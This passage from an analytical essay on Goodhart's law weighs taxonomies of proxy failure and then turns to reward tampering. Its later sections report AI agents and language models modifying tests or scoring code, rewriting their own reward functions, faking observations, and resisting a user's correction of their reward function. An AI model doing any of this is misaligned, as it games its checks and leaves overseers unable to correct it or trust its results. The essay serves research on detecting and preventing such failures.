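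To get ordinary states back, somebody has to specify which conditions count as alike, for instance that this June's exam resembles last June's. A model with a weekly cycle can treat day 9 as day 2 only because the process repeats every week, which is a fact about the world and doesn't follow from the notation. A quantilizer, the usual remedy for extremal failure, has the same limit. It could restrict the ministry to exam papers it already understands, but it couldn't return the ministry to last year's conditions.

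Enlarging the state doesn't help when the goal is indeterminate, because if some of the values V_c(s) don't exist, V′ has the same gaps. Another reader of Steiner's posts proposed a similar construction, arguing that a person can prefer apples in one environment and crisps in another without any problem, as long as their preferences are coherent within each environment and about which environment to be in. Steiner replied that people's preferences aren't coherent even within a single environment. Building a large utility function out of small local ones therefore leaves the same problem in the smallest ones.

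A defender could add the method of inference to c, so that V′ has a value for each method. But then the verdict can change with the method, and nothing in the enlarged state favors one method over another.

It also doesn't help when the optimization itself changes the goal. The ministry that has come to equate education with scores is doing perfectly by V′, which always uses the current goal. This matters for AI, because Carroll and colleagues find that alignment techniques that assume static preferences may implicitly reward a system for influencing what its users want. They compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and conclude that each either tends to permit undesirable influence or is too averse to risk.

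### How much of the goal a model can idealize

Defenders of the four types can answer that every model idealizes, and that assuming a determinate V is harmless. The reader who questioned Steiner's list argued along these lines that assuming true values exist is assuming the best case. If proxies fail even then, dropping the assumption can't make the problem easier. This is a good defence of Goodhart's law as a warning, but a weaker defence of the list of four, because other kinds of failure may arise only when the assumption is dropped.

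Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a more precise answer. Neth compares a proxy with a "true utility function", but he notes that the model doesn't require value to come in one true set of numbers. In decision theory, a utility function is normally unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so u and au + b represent the same values whenever a is greater than 0, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Some of Neth's conditions for proxy failure require even less.

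His point also applies to the four types. U has the same correlation with V as with aV + b, and the expected values of V and aV + b peak at the same score. So it doesn't matter that learning has no natural unit or zero point.

If failure means that V eventually falls as U rises, only the order of the states matters, so a transformation that preserves their order doesn't change whether there is a failure. Correlation also depends on the distances between values. If V is standard normal and U equals V, their correlation is 1. Replacing V with V³ while keeping U the same preserves every state's rank but lowers the correlation to about 0.77.

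None of these transformations can change which of two states is better. That ranking depends on how much of one good somebody decides is worth giving up for another. Neth deliberately sets this question aside. His true utility function already contains the trade-offs, and the problem he studies arises even if there is a correct way to make them. His answer therefore applies to a goal that lacks a scale, but not to one that lacks weights for the different goods.

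The difference can decide whether a Goodhart effect has happened at all. Suppose the goal of schooling has two parts, mathematics and civic judgement, and each varies across schools with a variance of 1. The test measures mathematics exactly and ignores civic judgement. At first the two parts have a correlation of 0.8. Then the ministry rewards high scores, schools move hours from one subject to the other, and the correlation becomes −0.5 while the variances stay the same. (The numbers are illustrative.)

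| Weight on mathematics | Weight on civic judgement | Correlation of U and V before | Correlation of U and V after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.88 | −0.19 |

Before the rewards, the test looked like a good proxy under either weighting. Afterwards, it is still a good proxy for somebody who cares mostly about mathematics, but useless for somebody who cares mostly about civic judgement. Whether the relationship collapsed therefore depends on which weighting the country has settled on. If nothing settles the weighting, there is no definite Goodhart effect for any of the four types to classify. This part of the objection holds even if we enlarge the state and accept Neth's point about scales.

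A disputed goal doesn't always put a failure beyond the four types. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi offered a bounty for rat tails, as John and colleagues recount. Soon tailless rats were running around the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward. The officials could have disagreed about how to weigh the risk of plague against the cost of the scheme, but on any plausible weighting, the count of tails had stopped measuring progress against the rats.

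A defender can turn this into a rule that a Goodhart effect has occurred only if the relationship collapses for every goal that people could reasonably attribute to the regulator. The rule doesn't require a single true V, and it covers a goal that changes, since the old and new goals can both be candidates. But it doesn't settle cases where the relationship collapses for some candidate goals and not others. The ministry that now equates education with scores has failed by its old goal but succeeded by its new one, so anyone who calls this a failure first has to argue that the old goal is the one that counts.

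## The case for replacing the four types with another scheme

Defenders and opponents of the four types both ask whether a new failure reduces to one of them, but some critics think the answer would reveal little because the four are not basic kinds. By analogy, an insurer might sort road accidents under icy roads, worn brakes and other drivers. An accident in which another driver with worn brakes slides on ice belongs under all three headings, so the insurer would learn little from finding that a new sort of accident "reduces" to one of them. Critics who think the list of Goodhart failures has a similar flaw have proposed several ways to repair or replace it.

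### Objections to regressional and adversarial failure

In *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, the forum user grue_slinky argues that regressional failure isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. Suppose taller basketball players are better on average all the way up the range. Choosing the tallest still won't find the best player, because height is an imperfect guide to skill. But height is no worse a guide among the tallest players than among players of ordinary height. The relationship between height and skill hasn't collapsed, so height hasn't "ceased to be a good measure".

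The all-normal model makes this claim precise. At every score, expected V is half the score, and actual V varies around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The correlation between score and V falls to 0.27 among schools that score at least 4, but only because their scores are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.39 compared with 1.41 across all schools. These figures come from an illustrative calculation. In an aside, grue_slinky mentions this effect of a narrower range and doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind.

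The disagreement therefore depends on what "statistical relationship" means in Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. Regressional failure qualifies if the phrase means the correlation, which collapses, but not if it means the expected value of V at each value of U, which doesn't change. The definition that grue_slinky prefers excludes regressional failure because it counts only failures that go beyond the error an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable. The post allows one exception, which is that people may underestimate how far the extremes of two highly correlated variables diverge, and "regressional" could name that surprise. But then the failure would disappear once the ministry learned to halve its scores.

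The objection is convincing for normal noise but much less so for noise with heavy tails. If one school in a hundred has very erratic scores, expected V can fall as the score rises at the top of the range. Dropping the regressional type would remove the harmless case of normal noise from the list and leave the harmful heavy-tailed case to be classified as extremal.

The complaint about adversarial failure is that Garrabrant defines it in terms of agents but defines the other types, with the possible exception of causal, statistically. By the time of the post, grue_slinky had largely accepted this mix, reasoning that no single formalism fits the phenomenon, but noted that it is hard to prove that the types in a mixed list don't overlap or that they cover every case. In Manheim and Garrabrant's own account, adversaries work through the other mechanisms. The label "adversarial" identifies who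 caused the failure, whereas the other three describe how it happened. If a head teacher keeps weak pupils at home on test day, the failure is adversarial, but the average score rises in the same way as it would if the ministry had ordered them to stay home.

A cleaner scheme would separate how a measure fails from who causes the failure. It would have three mechanisms, each of which the regulator or somebody else could set off. It would still have to record who set off the mechanism, because an opponent looks for the weakest point in a measure, which random noise might never hit, and keeping the proxy secret only helps against somebody who would exploit it.

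Manheim replied in the comments that he had conceded or addressed the points in much of his later work. He said that he and Garrabrant had been very clear that the adversarial type was less well understood than the others. He did not argue that regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law, but he suggested that his newer posts on selection and control might clarify how regressional failure differs from extremal failure.

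In the same post, grue_slinky also tries to subdivide adversarial failure, but calls that section "very half-baked". It describes two ways incentives can go wrong when a principal who wants V has to delegate to an agent with another goal. The highest reward can be in the wrong place, or it can be in the right place while smaller rewards along the way point in the wrong direction. For example, a tax might take 10% of all income from anyone earning up to $50,000 and 15% of all income from anyone earning more. Somebody earning $50,000 keeps $45,000, but somebody earning $52,000 keeps only $44,200. (The rates are from the post and the incomes are illustrative.) In another example, a programmer trained an agent to navigate a room, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were common and the positive one was hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave quickly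 with a reward of zero.

The navigation example fits poorly with the 2018 set-up, where the regulator keeps the states with the highest U. If those states also have the highest V, nothing goes wrong. But a learner that improves in small steps may never find them. A more thorough search would help this learner, whereas it makes extremal failure worse. A defender could fairly reply that a failure caused by too little optimization isn't a Goodhart effect, but that again depends on the definition.

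None of this amounts to a new scheme. In an earlier comment, grue_slinky admitted not knowing how to reclassify the failures and took that difficulty as some evidence for Garrabrant's list.

### Sorting by the regulator's mistake

Justin Shovelain, of the research organization Convergence Analysis, developed a more ambitious replacement. His colleague Mateusz presents it in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* as a complete categorization of the causes of Goodhart problems. The scheme starts from what the regulator believes about cause and effect.

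The regulator represents those beliefs in a causal diagram, in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Each node's value is a function of the nodes that point to it and its own random component. In the simplest useful diagram, the regulator's intervention affects the goal V, which affects the measure U. A regulator can be wrong about the arrows (structure), the formulas attached to them (function) or the distribution of the random components (randomness). They are listed in this order because a formula for how lessons affect learning is useless if lessons have no effect.

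Each error can also arise in three ways. The regulator may have learned something false, it may have learned something true that stopped being true before it acted, or its own action may have made the belief false. The table gives a school example for each of the nine combinations of error and cause.

| Error about | False from the start | Outdated when the ministry acts | Made false by the ministry's action |
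|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The ministry thinks exam technique improves learning and pays for lessons in it. | Exams move to computers, and typing speed starts to affect scores. | The ministry pays bonuses for high scores, and head teachers start choosing who sits the exam. |
| Function | It assumes that every extra lesson adds the same amount of learning, but the benefit levels off. | Pupils start using a new textbook, and each lesson adds less than it used to. | It expands tutoring so fast that it has to hire worse tutors, and each lesson adds less. |
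| Randomness | It assumes that marking errors are always small, but a few are enormous. | An epidemic makes pupils' results far more erratic. | It doubles the number of exams, and hurried markers make larger errors. |

In an appendix, Mateusz places Garrabrant's four types in different parts of this scheme. Causal failure is an error about structure, typically because the intervention doesn't affect the goal at all. Extremal failure is a special case of an error about function. Adversarial failure occurs when the world has changed between learning and acting, so it corresponds to a column of the table rather than a row. This fits the complaint that "adversarial" classifies failures on a different basis from the other labels. But the choice of column seems slightly wrong. If head teachers respond to the ministry's bonuses, the ministry's own action caused the change, so the case belongs in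 the last column.

Regressional failure is the hardest to place. Mateusz says it occurs when the intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the goal, and that Garrabrant's "noise" is this direct connection. The noise can't be one of the diagram's random components, because nothing else in the diagram affects those. In Garrabrant's model the ministry only selects schools and changes nothing about them, so the intervention makes most sense as the choice of school. Choosing a different school changes how much the pupils know and how lucky their scores were, so it affects the measure both through the goal and directly. But if a ministry understands all this and forecasts V as half the score, it has no false belief left to correct, and the correlation among top schools is still 0.27.

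None of the four types falls in the randomness row, even though some mistakes there are common. One is to act on an unusual result and then credit the action when the next result is more normal. In the all-normal model, a school that scores −4 this year has an expected score of −2 next year if its luck is drawn afresh. Inspectors who visit in between will appear to have raised its score by 2 points even if they did nothing. (The numbers are illustrative.) Errors about randomness don't change the regulator's best intervention if the noise is simply added to the goal. But planners who assume that accident severities have a thin tail, when the tail is fat, will prepare too little for the worst accidents.

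The scheme's premise is that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding the causal relations between intervention, goal and measure. Mateusz also mentions limits on computation, but treats them as hard to separate from ignorance. The windmill case from the 2018 paper tests this premise. If the developer knows that the windmills will slow the wind, but builds them anyway because the site will still be profitable, the relationship breaks even though the developer made no mistake.

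Mateusz can exclude this case because he defines a Goodhart failure differently. The outcome has to fall short of what the regulator expected, and on learning this, the regulator has to see that it should have acted differently. This makes the premise nearly true by definition, because a regulator with a correct model and unlimited computing power takes the best available action and so, apart from bad luck, never has a reason to regret it. The premise is useful as advice on where to look for avoidable errors, but less useful to somebody whose measure will fail however well they understand it. It doesn't help when the goal is unsettled, since the diagram needs a utility function over V.

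The scheme clearly handles drift and invalid proxies better than the four types do. An exam that never measured learning and one that has gone out of date each have a column, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's definition excludes them unless optimization caused the problem. The drawback is that the scheme covers far more than Goodhart's law. Some of Mateusz's examples fit the law well, such as drugs that target amyloid plaques, which may be only a symptom of Alzheimer's disease. Others, such as the belief before Kepler that planets move in circles at constant speed, involve no proxy that anyone is optimizing.

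Mateusz also weakens the distinction between his columns. He writes that, strictly speaking, no action can change a correct causal diagram. If bonuses lead head teachers to exclude pupils, a full diagram would have shown that link beforehand, so every error in the last column was already an error of learning. He adds that the difference between a false belief and an outdated one doesn't matter for his purpose, which is to learn a diagram that works in future, but that difference is the main thing to establish for anyone who wants to know whether optimization broke the measure.

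### One mechanism for every field

John and colleagues propose a single mechanism, whereas Shovelain's scheme has nine cells. Whenever somebody selects or rewards using an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal.

The pressure operates even when no one cheats. Suppose an hour of teaching adds 1 unit to both learning (V) and scores (U), while an hour of coaching adds 2 units to scores and nothing to learning. A school that teaches for 10 hours has V = 10 and U = 10. A school that splits those hours equally between teaching and coaching has V = 5 and U = 15, so it gets the ministry's money, and other schools copy it. The same pressure favors every easy way to raise U, including altering the answer sheets. On this account, tampering and coaching are products of the same process, so it matters much less whether tampering is a fifth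 type.

The same pressure drives the proxy treadmill, which the four types leave out. But the ministry can't choose a remedy from the mechanism alone, since sealing the answer sheets does nothing about coaching. The mechanism also fits badly where nobody responds to the proxy, as when a person carries an umbrella to make it rain.

One published commentary calls for an even more general account. The commentator objects that John and colleagues describe physiology in terms of "goals" and "agents" while presenting proxy failure as more basic than intention. The commentator instead suggests adaptive control, a branch of engineering concerned with steering a system under uncertain or changing conditions. A controller reads a signal from a target system and acts on it, and the target adjusts in response, so each in effect controls the other. On this account, a signal that only misrepresents the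 target doesn't count as proxy failure. The commentator admits that adaptive control has no single agreed framework, and that "adaptation" may not mean the same thing in engineering as in biology.

The proposal applies to more fields than the four types do, but it covers fewer failures. If the target has to adjust to the controller, then choosing the tallest basketball player and carrying the umbrella are not proxy failures. The remaining failures are mostly what Garrabrant called adversarial Goodhart, except that the adversary doesn't have to want anything.

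### Sorting by how bad the outcome is

The last alternative classifies failures by what further optimization does to the goal, regardless of cause. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang separate weak from strong effects mainly by the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider the expected value of V among the selected options, and define four outcomes that can occur as the threshold for U rises.

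| Outcome | Correlation of U and V among the selected | Expected V among the selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Shrinks to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Approaches its minimum |

The all-normal model is benign by these definitions. (*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses "benign" for what this scheme calls "no Goodhart".) So under this scheme, the dispute about regressional failure has a clear answer, which is that the loss of correlation doesn't matter when the noise is normal.

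Which outcome occurs depends largely on how quickly large errors become rare. The next table gives expected V among the schools whose score exceeds a threshold, when V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise has one of three shapes. (The figures are illustrative calculations. The normal noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15. The other two have a mean of 0.15, and the power-law noise is never below 0.1 and has a density proportional to 1/x⁴.)

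| Threshold for U | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

To pass a threshold of 10, a school with V = 1 needs noise of at least 9, and a school with V = 0 needs at least 10. With power-law noise, the school with V = 1 is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass, so passing gives almost no information about V. With exponential noise, it is nearly 800 times as likely to pass at every threshold above 1, so the exponential column never changes. With normal noise, the ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises.

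El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why power-law noise can also make the correlation negative. The more noise a school needs to pass, the further it tends to overshoot the threshold. With the density in the table and a threshold of 10, the expected score of a school that passes is 15 if V = 0 and 14.5 if V = 1. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse schools.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a limit on how selective to be when discrepancies have thick tails. If the correlation between U and V across all options is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed noise, by their approximation, a correlation of 0.97 is enough to select about the top 1 in 3,000.

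The labels "strong" and "weak" are less settled than the mathematics. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case strong because the correlation becomes negative. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definitions, it is only weak, because expected V falls toward 0.5, the average of all schools, rather than 0. The ministry loses everything moderate selection had gained but ends up no worse off than if it had picked schools at random.

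Much worse outcomes are possible when the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a case where the discrepancy has the same mean and variance at every value of V, but a thicker tail where V is lower. As the threshold rises, expected V falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that dependence can even reverse the effect of tail thickness. In their example, large discrepancies go with small values of V, and expected V shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means a thinner tail. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts expected V by a factor of about 100 if b is 3, and about 1,000 if b is 4. "Beware of heavy tails" is therefore a safe rule only when the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and a regulator can seldom check whether it is.

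Somebody deciding whether to keep optimizing would learn more from these schemes than from the four types, which don't distinguish a harmless shortfall from a disaster. But a severity label doesn't identify what went wrong. In Garrabrant's disc model, the standard example of extremal failure, expected V also ends at its average, so it gets the same "weak" label as the power-law schools. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm tested with a measure that underestimated how much users become hooked on what they see. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but of 100,000 candidates, the one it ranked first scored 986 on the goal, while the best scored 56,539. The designers could know that this failure was severe without knowing that they had misjudged users' susceptibility.

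*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* claims less for this kind of analysis, placing its own results within the regressional type. On that reading, severity subdivides one of the four types rather than replacing them.

The severity schemes also can't detect failures caused by intervening on a proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi represent all optimization by looking only at cases where U exceeds a threshold, which describes selection well but intervention badly. By this method, umbrellas would look like a good proxy for rain, even though carrying one can't end a drought. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, treats causality separately, with another list of types sorted by causal structure, like the first row of Shovelain's table. It distinguishes three structures that can make a proxy diverge from its goal: a common cause, a new arrangement it calls "mirror confounding",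 and a cascade.

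## Tampering with the measurement

Of the five proposed additions, tampering is the one most plausibly covered by the original four types. Manheim and Garrabrant described a case of it in 2018. In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind argued that tampering in general is causal Goodhart.

### An extra cause of the proxy

Krakovna and Kumar wanted to match Garrabrant's list with another classification of AI failures, based on the gaps between what designers want, the objective they write down, the code that implements it and the system's eventual behaviour. They put tampering in the gap between the written objective and the code because it exploits flaws such as a bug that lets an agent overwrite its own reward.

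Their argument rests on a small causal diagram. Normally the goal V causes the proxy U, as when learning raises test scores. An agent tampers when it acts on a further variable, W, that also affects the proxy:

V → U ← W

Here W stands for something in the world that the agent can change, such as the parameters of a reward function, the feedback that people give a system, the settings of a sensor or the status of a shutdown button. (In Garrabrant's model, W stood for an adversary's goal.) Changing W raises U by a route that doesn't pass through V, so the failure is causal Goodhart.

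Krakovna and Kumar illustrate this with the grid world of rocks and diamonds, where the agent can change what each object is worth. V is the number of diamonds delivered. If the agent makes rocks count in its favour, every rock it delivers raises U but not V.

They treat gaming differently. When an agent exploits a badly written objective without touching the measurement, they usually class it as extremal Goodhart. Their example is a boat in a racing game that circles to hit the same reward blocks repeatedly, because this scores more than following the course. They are unsure where adversarial Goodhart belongs, since an adversary can exploit any of the gaps.

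The diagram has a precedent in metric manipulation, a sub-case of causal Goodhart in the 2018 paper. A teacher who changes every grade makes the grades useless as a measure of learning, and one who changes only some makes them less useful. If somebody else rewards the teacher for high grades, this becomes a cobra effect. The extra cause of U that the teacher changes then corresponds to W. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this cobra effect as "a form of causal Goodhart using metric manipulation", although they list it under the adversarial type.

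The same act can therefore be causal or adversarial, depending on who the teacher is. In a school, that is easy to find out. It is harder for an AI system that learns from rewards. If the designers are the regulator and the system is an agent they have rewarded for U, its tampering is adversarial. If the system is merely the instrument through which the designers act, the failure is causal. In the 2018 model of the cobra effect, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus U. A system that starts training with no goal at all ends up, on that formula, with U alone. It has no rival goal for the tampering to serve, which makes the causal label a little more natural for such a system than for a teacher who wants a bonus. (Manheim and Garrabrant don't apply their formula to this case.)

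*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* takes the other side and tentatively defines this sort of tampering as adversarial. In such cases, the agent has so much influence over what gets reported that deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. The post compares this with executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, who inflated earnings statements when their bonuses depended on reported earnings, and questions whether the two cases belong together. If "adversarial" only describes who acted, which is a separate dispute, both cases can be called adversarial even if they differ in other ways.

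### When selection finds the tampering

A small example makes "easier" precise. Suppose a school has ten units of effort to spend. Each unit of honest teaching adds 1 to both V and U, and each unit of tampering adds 3 to U and nothing to V. If the school spends t units on tampering, then

U = (10 − t) + 3t = 10 + 2t

V = 10 − t

An honest school has U = V = 10. A school that does nothing but tamper has U = 30 and V = 0, and the proxy prefers it. Tampering pays as long as it adds more than 1 to U per unit of effort. A ministry that guards the answer sheets well enough to bring the figure down to 0.8 has removed the incentive. It could also inspect schools and cancel the scores of those it catches, but it would have to catch more than two-thirds of the tamperers before honest teaching gave the higher expected score. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

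So far the example fits Krakovna and Kumar's diagram, with t in place of W. Now suppose that nobody at the ministry intervenes on any of the variables. The ministry has a large pool of policies, each a complete way of running a school. Under one policy in 1,000, the school spends all its effort on tampering, and under the rest it doesn't tamper. The ministry draws some policies at random, tries them out and adopts the one with the highest U.

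| Policies drawn | Chance that at least one tampers | Expected V of the policy adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.1 |

The ministry only selected, yet it still ended up with tampering. Under Garrabrant's test, a causal failure disappears when one samples a high-U world instead of bringing it about. This failure remains, so it is not causal by that test. It looks extremal, since a light search is nearly harmless and a thorough one is ruinous.

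Quantilizing, the remedy for extremal failure, also helps here. A quantilizer that picked at random from the top 1% of the pool would choose a tampering policy one time in ten, because tamperers make up a tenth of that group. Expected V would be 9, compared with 3.7 for the best of 1,000 draws. This works only because tampering is rare in the pool. If one policy in 50 tampered, the top 1% would consist entirely of tampering policies.

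The two verdicts are consistent because they apply at different levels of description. Someone inside a tampering school intervenes on the answer sheets, while the ministry only selects among whole policies. The result of the sampling test depends on whether the "world" being sampled is a school before anyone has touched the sheets or a policy that already includes tampering. Manheim and Garrabrant make the related point that mistakes about causes can lead to extremal or worse regressional effects if the regulator selects instead of intervening.

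Demski and Garrabrant's uncertainty about machines that seize their own reward signal involves the same distinction. They suggest an extremal reading, in which typical actions leave the signal alone but the highest-scoring ones don't, and a causal reading, in which the machine's intervention breaks the link between the signal and the behaviour people want. In reinforcement learning both can be true at once, because training selects policies that earn high rewards and the selected policy then acts on the world.

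Experiments with small simulated agents show the pattern in the table. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) built grid worlds of 7 to 20 squares a side, each with a special tile that corrupted the reward or the observations it was based on. ("Wireheading" is an older name for this kind of tampering, from experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains' reward centres.) In one version, stepping on the tile replaced every later reward with about 10¹⁶. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently.

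More capable tools may also give an AI agent more options. NIST, the United States standards agency, points out that letting an agent write and run code gives it many new ways to find unintended solutions to a test.

### Remedies for tampering

The case against reduction is strongest on remedies. Krakovna and Kumar themselves supplied much of the material for it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which they wrote with Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter and revised in 2021. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function, which turns information into a reward, from tampering with the information that function receives. In a school exam, the first would be rewriting the mark scheme and the second would be swapping the answer sheets.

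Everitt and colleagues study the first kind in a version of rocks and diamonds where the reward function starts out wrong. It rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. A user in the grid will correct it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also reach the tiles that set the two values. With one diamond and three rocks (illustrative numbers), the possibilities include these:

| What the agent does | Reward it observes (U) | Reward the designers intended (V) |
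|---|---|---|
| Passes the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | 3 | −3 |
| Makes both objects worth +1 and delivers everything | 4 | −2 |

An agent that maximizes observed reward picks the last row. Under the proposed remedy, the agent judges every future it considers by its current reward function. Changing the function then doesn't raise a plan's score, because the agent doesn't use the changed function to score the plan.

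If the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change how it acts in future, it has a reason to protect its present function from any change, including the user's correction. It therefore avoids the user and delivers rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its present function has no reason to protect or alter it, so it passes the user, receives the correction and delivers the diamond. Both designs stop the agent from changing the tiles, but only the second gives the designers what they wanted.

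Even that result depends on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the reward function, the agent might gain from changing the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

Another approach is to make the agent learn what the user intends, in a way that the agent can't steer. The agent might treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended function, and would then go to the user as soon as possible. This removes the incentive to rewrite the function but leaves an incentive to get information, which Everitt and colleagues warn could extend to forcefully interrogating the user.

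None of this deals with false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees through a camera and can cover part of the lens with pictures of diamonds. Judging this plan by the present reward function doesn't help, because that function would count the pictures as diamonds. The remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, or on its whole history of actions and observations. An agent that has stuck a picture on its lens needn't believe there is another diamond in the world.

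History-based rewards don't in general prevent the first kind of tampering, since the old reward function can't penalize anything once a new one has replaced it. Belief-based rewards also create a new target for tampering. Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that gets more reward the tidier it believes the room to be, and that could edit that belief in its memory. Everitt and colleagues respond by applying the earlier trick again. The agent judges its plans with its present model of the world, so it has no reason to alter the model.

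These remedies don't fix an ordinary causal mistake, such as a ministry paying for lessons in exam technique because it thinks they improve learning. Judging the plan by the present mark scheme changes nothing, since nobody is trying to alter the scheme, and neither does protecting the answer sheets, since they are genuine. The ministry needs to find out that the lessons don't raise V so that it can stop paying for them.

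The same knowledge doesn't cure tampering and may make it worse. An agent that pursues U and learns the diagram V → U ← W has learned that there is a W to act on. A ministry that wants V is better off with a correct causal model. If an agent wants U, however, its designers may be worse off when it has one. (Neither paper draws this comparison with an ordinary causal mistake.)

A defender of the reduction can answer that the remedies are still causal in a broader sense. Krakovna and Kumar wrote that existing solutions to tampering change the causal diagram to remove the incentive. The later paper describes nearly all its remedies as ways of keeping sensitive variables off the causal paths that the agent optimizes. So causal diagrams are the right tool for analysing both problems, but that doesn't show that a remedy for one will work for the other.

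### Tampering and gaming in current systems

The evidence from recent AI systems mixes tampering with gaming, and the boundary between them is unclear. Everitt and colleagues don't count gaming a reward function as reward tampering, yet they call tampering with the function's inputs a kind of gaming. Majha and colleagues conjecture that tampering and gaming are the only two ways an AI system's goals can diverge from its designers' goals. In their view, an agent can tamper even if the designers wrote a perfect reward function, so improving the proxy would not prevent tampering.

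*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking and calls the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". If the description of the state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalize them. The paper's definition doesn't need the distinction. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher.

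The honest and tampering schools meet this definition, since the proxy ranks the tampering school higher, 30 to 10, and the goal ranks the honest school higher, 10 to 0. A robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned but rewards it only for the attic also meets the definition. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but the owner would rather have those two rooms clean, and nobody has tampered with anything. The definition is also very broad. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies count, including randomized ones, a pair of rewards fails to meet it only if both rank policies identically or one gives every policy the same value.

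The enlarged state treats the measuring instrument as part of the world. Everitt and colleagues note that a standard model of states, actions and rewards is not enough to identify tampering with a reward function. Someone must also specify which part of the world is the reward function and what the agent may do to it. Without that, altering the mark scheme is just another move between enlarged states, like teaching an extra lesson.

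In practice, people usually know which part is the measuring instrument. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI models, describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, which is tampering. It also describes models that gained access to an existing answer or used other loopholes, and many of these cases are better described as gaming.

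A faulty test can encourage both gaming and tampering. *EvilGenie* (2025), a collection of programming problems for measuring reward hacking, includes nine whose instructions don't settle what the correct output is. In some of them the expected answer is arbitrary, so a model can hardly pass without either writing the expected answers into its program, which is gaming, or modifying the tests, which is tampering. Reward hacking was much more common on these problems. Here the proxy was invalid before any tampering, and that made tampering attractive. It is debatable what the model should have done.

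Some cases are hard to classify. In one of the eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a model reaches its sales quota by logging an invalid sale. The paper calls this specification gaming, but it is also tampering by the definition used here, because the false entry alters the record used to compute the proxy.

There is some evidence that gaming a measure can lead to tampering with it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on a series of environments that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials in new environments, and further training against gaming didn't eliminate it. According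 to the review, such a curriculum may never arise naturally. Still, the experiment suggests that the same training pressure can produce both failures, which counts against treating tampering as a wholly separate type. Even a rate below 1% can matter when someone picks the best of many attempts, as the ministry did.

It is less clear whether such systems are adversaries. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes many cases from the past year that look deliberate. It cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit written rationale, and that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This is evidence that the models plan, but only weak evidence that they have a rival goal.

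Cheating can make a model's abilities very hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement, and other evidence led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

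Whether this cheating was tampering depends on the attempt. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, which covers both tampering and gaming. In the two examples it describes, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. These look more like gaming, because the scoring rule stayed the same and the scorer correctly recorded what the model submitted. However, a correct submission no longer showed that the model could solve the task. The three estimates therefore show how much a score can depend on the treatment of cheating in general, but not how much of the gap came from tampering.

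### Tampering by the three standards

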